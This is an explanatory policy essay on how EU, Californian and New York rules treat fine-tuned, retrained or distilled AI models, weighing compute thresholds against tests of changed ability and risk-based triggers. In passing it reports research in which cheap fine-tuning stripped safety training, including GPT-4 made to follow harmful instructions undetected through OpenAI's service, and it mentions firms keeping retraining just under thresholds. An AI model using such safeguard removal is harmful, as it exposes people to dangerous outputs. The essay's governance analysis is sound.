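California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, sets a fixed threshold, covering developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The total includes compute they use for later fine-tuning, RL or other material changes to an earlier model. A company has to use that much compute itself, so light fine-tuning of another company's model doesn't bring it under the law. If a company used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to retrain a model that originally took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, it would be over the European threshold but not the Californian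 one.

California is stricter than Europe in one respect about changes a developer makes to its own model. A developer covered by SB 53 has to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. In Europe, the modified version remains the same model, though the developer has to keep its documentation up to date.

Neither approach deals well with distillation, which trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The student may gain much of its ability from a teacher that took far more compute to train, but the European total leaves out the teacher's training. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. New York has since amended the act, so this clause may not reflect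 current law, but it shows how a legislature can write such a rule.

### How far small retraining falls below the threshold

The removal experiments give a rough idea of how much retraining the European rule would miss. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained their largest models, with 1.03 billion weights, on about 20 tokens per weight, or about 20.6 billion tokens. Fine-tuning the same model takes about the same compute per token, so a modifier would reach the threshold at:

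20.6 billion / 3 ≈ 6.9 billion tokens

The model trained without most medical documents needed only 0.10 million tokens of retraining to match the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers, about 1/70,000 of the threshold. The model with suppression during pretraining needed 2.09 million tokens, which is still only about 1/3,300 of the threshold.

These models are far too small to fall under the rule. Pretraining one took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, nearly 800 times less than the level at which the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose. More importantly, matching the loss on papers didn't restore skill at answering medical questions, so the calculation doesn't show that 0.10 million tokens can bring back a missing subject.

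In a harder test, O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on 305 million tokens of biology papers, and the models still resisted relearning the dangerous knowledge. For a model with as much pretraining as theirs, the threshold for becoming a provider would be about 183 billion tokens, or 600 times as many. Someone could repeat the whole attack hundreds of times without reaching it, so the threshold can't distinguish a failed attempt to restore that knowledge from a successful one.

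### The case for a compute threshold

In its published answers to common questions, the European Commission says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", so that most developers can build on existing models without much regulatory burden. It did not intend the threshold to catch every risky modification. A broader threshold could affect many developers. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites a count of more than 900,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face, many of which seem to be modified versions of others. No regulator could examine them all, and compliance costs would fall most heavily on small firms.

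Compute is also easier to check than ability. A company can estimate it before training starts, either from the size of the model and the amount of data or from its processors and how long they will run. A relative threshold treats small and large models alike, since training a larger model on the same data takes more compute.

The rule covers retraining on the scale of Composer 2, where the parent model's documentation describes only a small part of the training. A modification that large probably uses a lot of new data, so it makes sense to ask the modifier for a copyright policy and a summary of the data. The Commission accepts that few modifications reach the threshold now, but expects more will as companies spend more on retraining.

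### The case against it

The main objection is that compute measures effort, while the legal test is about the size of the change. Williams and colleagues cite research by Davidson and colleagues on techniques for improving a model after pretraining. Most raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many by more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original training. Several techniques, such as better prompts or programs that let a model use tools, don't change the weights at all, so they can't trigger a threshold on training compute.

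The comparison with extra training compute is limited. A technique that matches a twentyfold increase in compute on one test may do nothing on another, and many such gains probably come from elicitation. Elicitation still matters to regulators, because an ability that a model almost never shows may become dangerous once the model shows it reliably.

Safeguards are even easier to change than abilities. Williams and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning undid safety training at low cost while leaving most of the model's abilities intact. In one case, researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make GPT-4 act on harmful instructions, and the company's checks did not detect it. In another, fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets accidentally weakened the safeguards.

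A company can also keep its retraining just below the threshold. If two companies retrain a model one after the other, each using 30% of the original compute, they could together add 60% without either becoming a provider.

Under the guidelines, compute is only an indicator of a significant change, so the Commission could in principle decide that a small but dangerous modification is significant. Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, notes that the Commission will assess modifications case by case. However, the Commission's published answers equate the exceptional circumstances with using more than a third of the compute. A small developer who reads them would reasonably conclude that it has nothing to assess.

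### Tests of changed ability

An alternative is to measure the change itself, as regulators do in other industries. In aviation, for example, a modification needs closer scrutiny if it appreciably affects an aircraft's weight, balance, strength or reliability, however many hours the work took.

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), written for the European Commission's research service, considers two ways to decide whether a modified model counts as new. One compares the abilities of the original and modified models, or their answers to individual questions. The other uses indirect measures, such as the compute and data used for fine-tuning. The Commission (2025) says that this work informed its guidelines, which use the indirect approach for now but leave open the use of benchmarks in future.

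Direct tests would catch a modification that makes a model much more capable with little compute, but a modifier can run them only after training, when the model already exists. Scores can also change a lot because of answer format. Some models gained dozens of points merely by learning to put their answer in a box. A trigger based on individual answers would react to harmless changes. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, about 14% of the answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse, although the average score hardly moved.

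A workable rule for derived models might require tests of only the abilities and safeguards that matter for serious harm, and more tests if those change. The testing would also have to include some retraining or careful prompting, since a simple test can miss abilities that these methods would bring out.

### Duties on the original developer

Another option is to make the parent model's developer responsible for changes it could reasonably expect. Before release, the developer could fine-tune the model on dangerous subjects, measure how much training it takes to gain the ability or remove the safeguards, and allow a margin for improvements by others. A company that offers fine-tuning only through its own service can also check who its customers are, inspect their data, limit how much they train and withdraw access.

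This approach concentrates the work on companies that have the money and expertise to do it. But Williams and colleagues warn that developers can't predict every modification, and that heavy responsibility may lead them to forbid harmless changes or monitor customers too closely. Many of these controls are impractical once a company has published a model's weights, because it can no longer see or stop what people do with them.

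A developer can use a licence to forbid modifications that remove safeguards, and to require anyone who makes them to pay for any harm that results. The Commission lets developers include narrow safety restrictions in a licence that otherwise qualifies as open source. A licence may deter a company with a reputation and assets to lose, but it won't stop an anonymous criminal. Ordinary liability law has a similar weakness, and it generally applies only after someone has suffered harm and can prove who caused it.

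Filtering a dangerous subject out of the pretraining data is more promising for models with public weights, because it works even if the person modifying the model doesn't cooperate. But it works only for subjects the developer thought to remove, and it may also remove useful knowledge. It wouldn't stop someone from making the model hostile or undoing its refusals, since neither requires knowledge of the removed subject.

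### A trigger based on risk

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance and duties on the original developer, then regulating modifiers if these prove insufficient. A modifier would have duties only if the parent model was already regulated and the modifier intentionally or knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards, or had other reason to believe the modification could have created an unacceptable risk. Such reasons include a warning from the parent's developer, a large improvement on tasks used in high-risk fields, or heavy use of compute.

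The modifier would then have to register with the authorities and show either that the risk remained acceptable or that it had taken measures to reduce it. Compute would still be a warning sign, but one of several. Williams and colleagues suggest initially setting its level at 10% of the compute threshold at which parent models are regulated. Under the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, that would be 10²⁴ FLOP. For a parent trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the existing European rule would allow 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of retraining, 33 times the proposed level.

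This seems to fit the evidence better than compute alone, because it covers someone who removes safeguards with a few hundred examples. Its weakness is that it depends on what the modifier knows. A company that fine-tunes on harmless data can damage the safeguards by accident, and without testing it may have no reason to suspect a problem. A short standard test of safeguards after fine-tuning would help, and the original developer could supply it with the model.

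### What regulators can infer from failures, compute and data

A model's failure outside its subject should reassure a regulator about safety only if the model never had the ability, or if its developer removed it and serious retraining has failed to restore it. The guidelines exempt models with a narrow range of abilities. A model trained only to transcribe speech, for example, isn't general-purpose, even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP. The nutrition models that answer a greeting with a carbohydrate value also look narrow in a test, but they came from general-purpose models and may have kept much of their knowledge.

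A modification that uses little compute can still greatly change how well a model uses abilities its parent already had, or how willing it is to use them. LIMO's large gains in mathematics, for example, came from only 817 solutions. Low compute is a better sign that a model has gained little new knowledge. Teaching a model a whole new field usually takes billions of tokens, so a developer who adds only a few thousand examples probably hasn't done so. But even a large amount of new knowledge may not trigger the rule, since Meditron and the Sailor models trained on that much text and are still well below the one-third threshold.

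Finally, a regulator who inspects only the fine-tuning data can miss broad effects of narrow training. Checking the data for dangerous material is worthwhile because gains in knowledge mostly stay close to the training subject, although Williams and colleagues note that data about biological weapons can be hard to separate from ordinary biology. Changes in conduct can spread much further, as they did after training on insecure code or lists of numbers. Most narrow datasets probably don't have such effects, but a regulator can't tell from the data alone which ones do, so someone has to test the finished model on subjects that its developer never meant to change.
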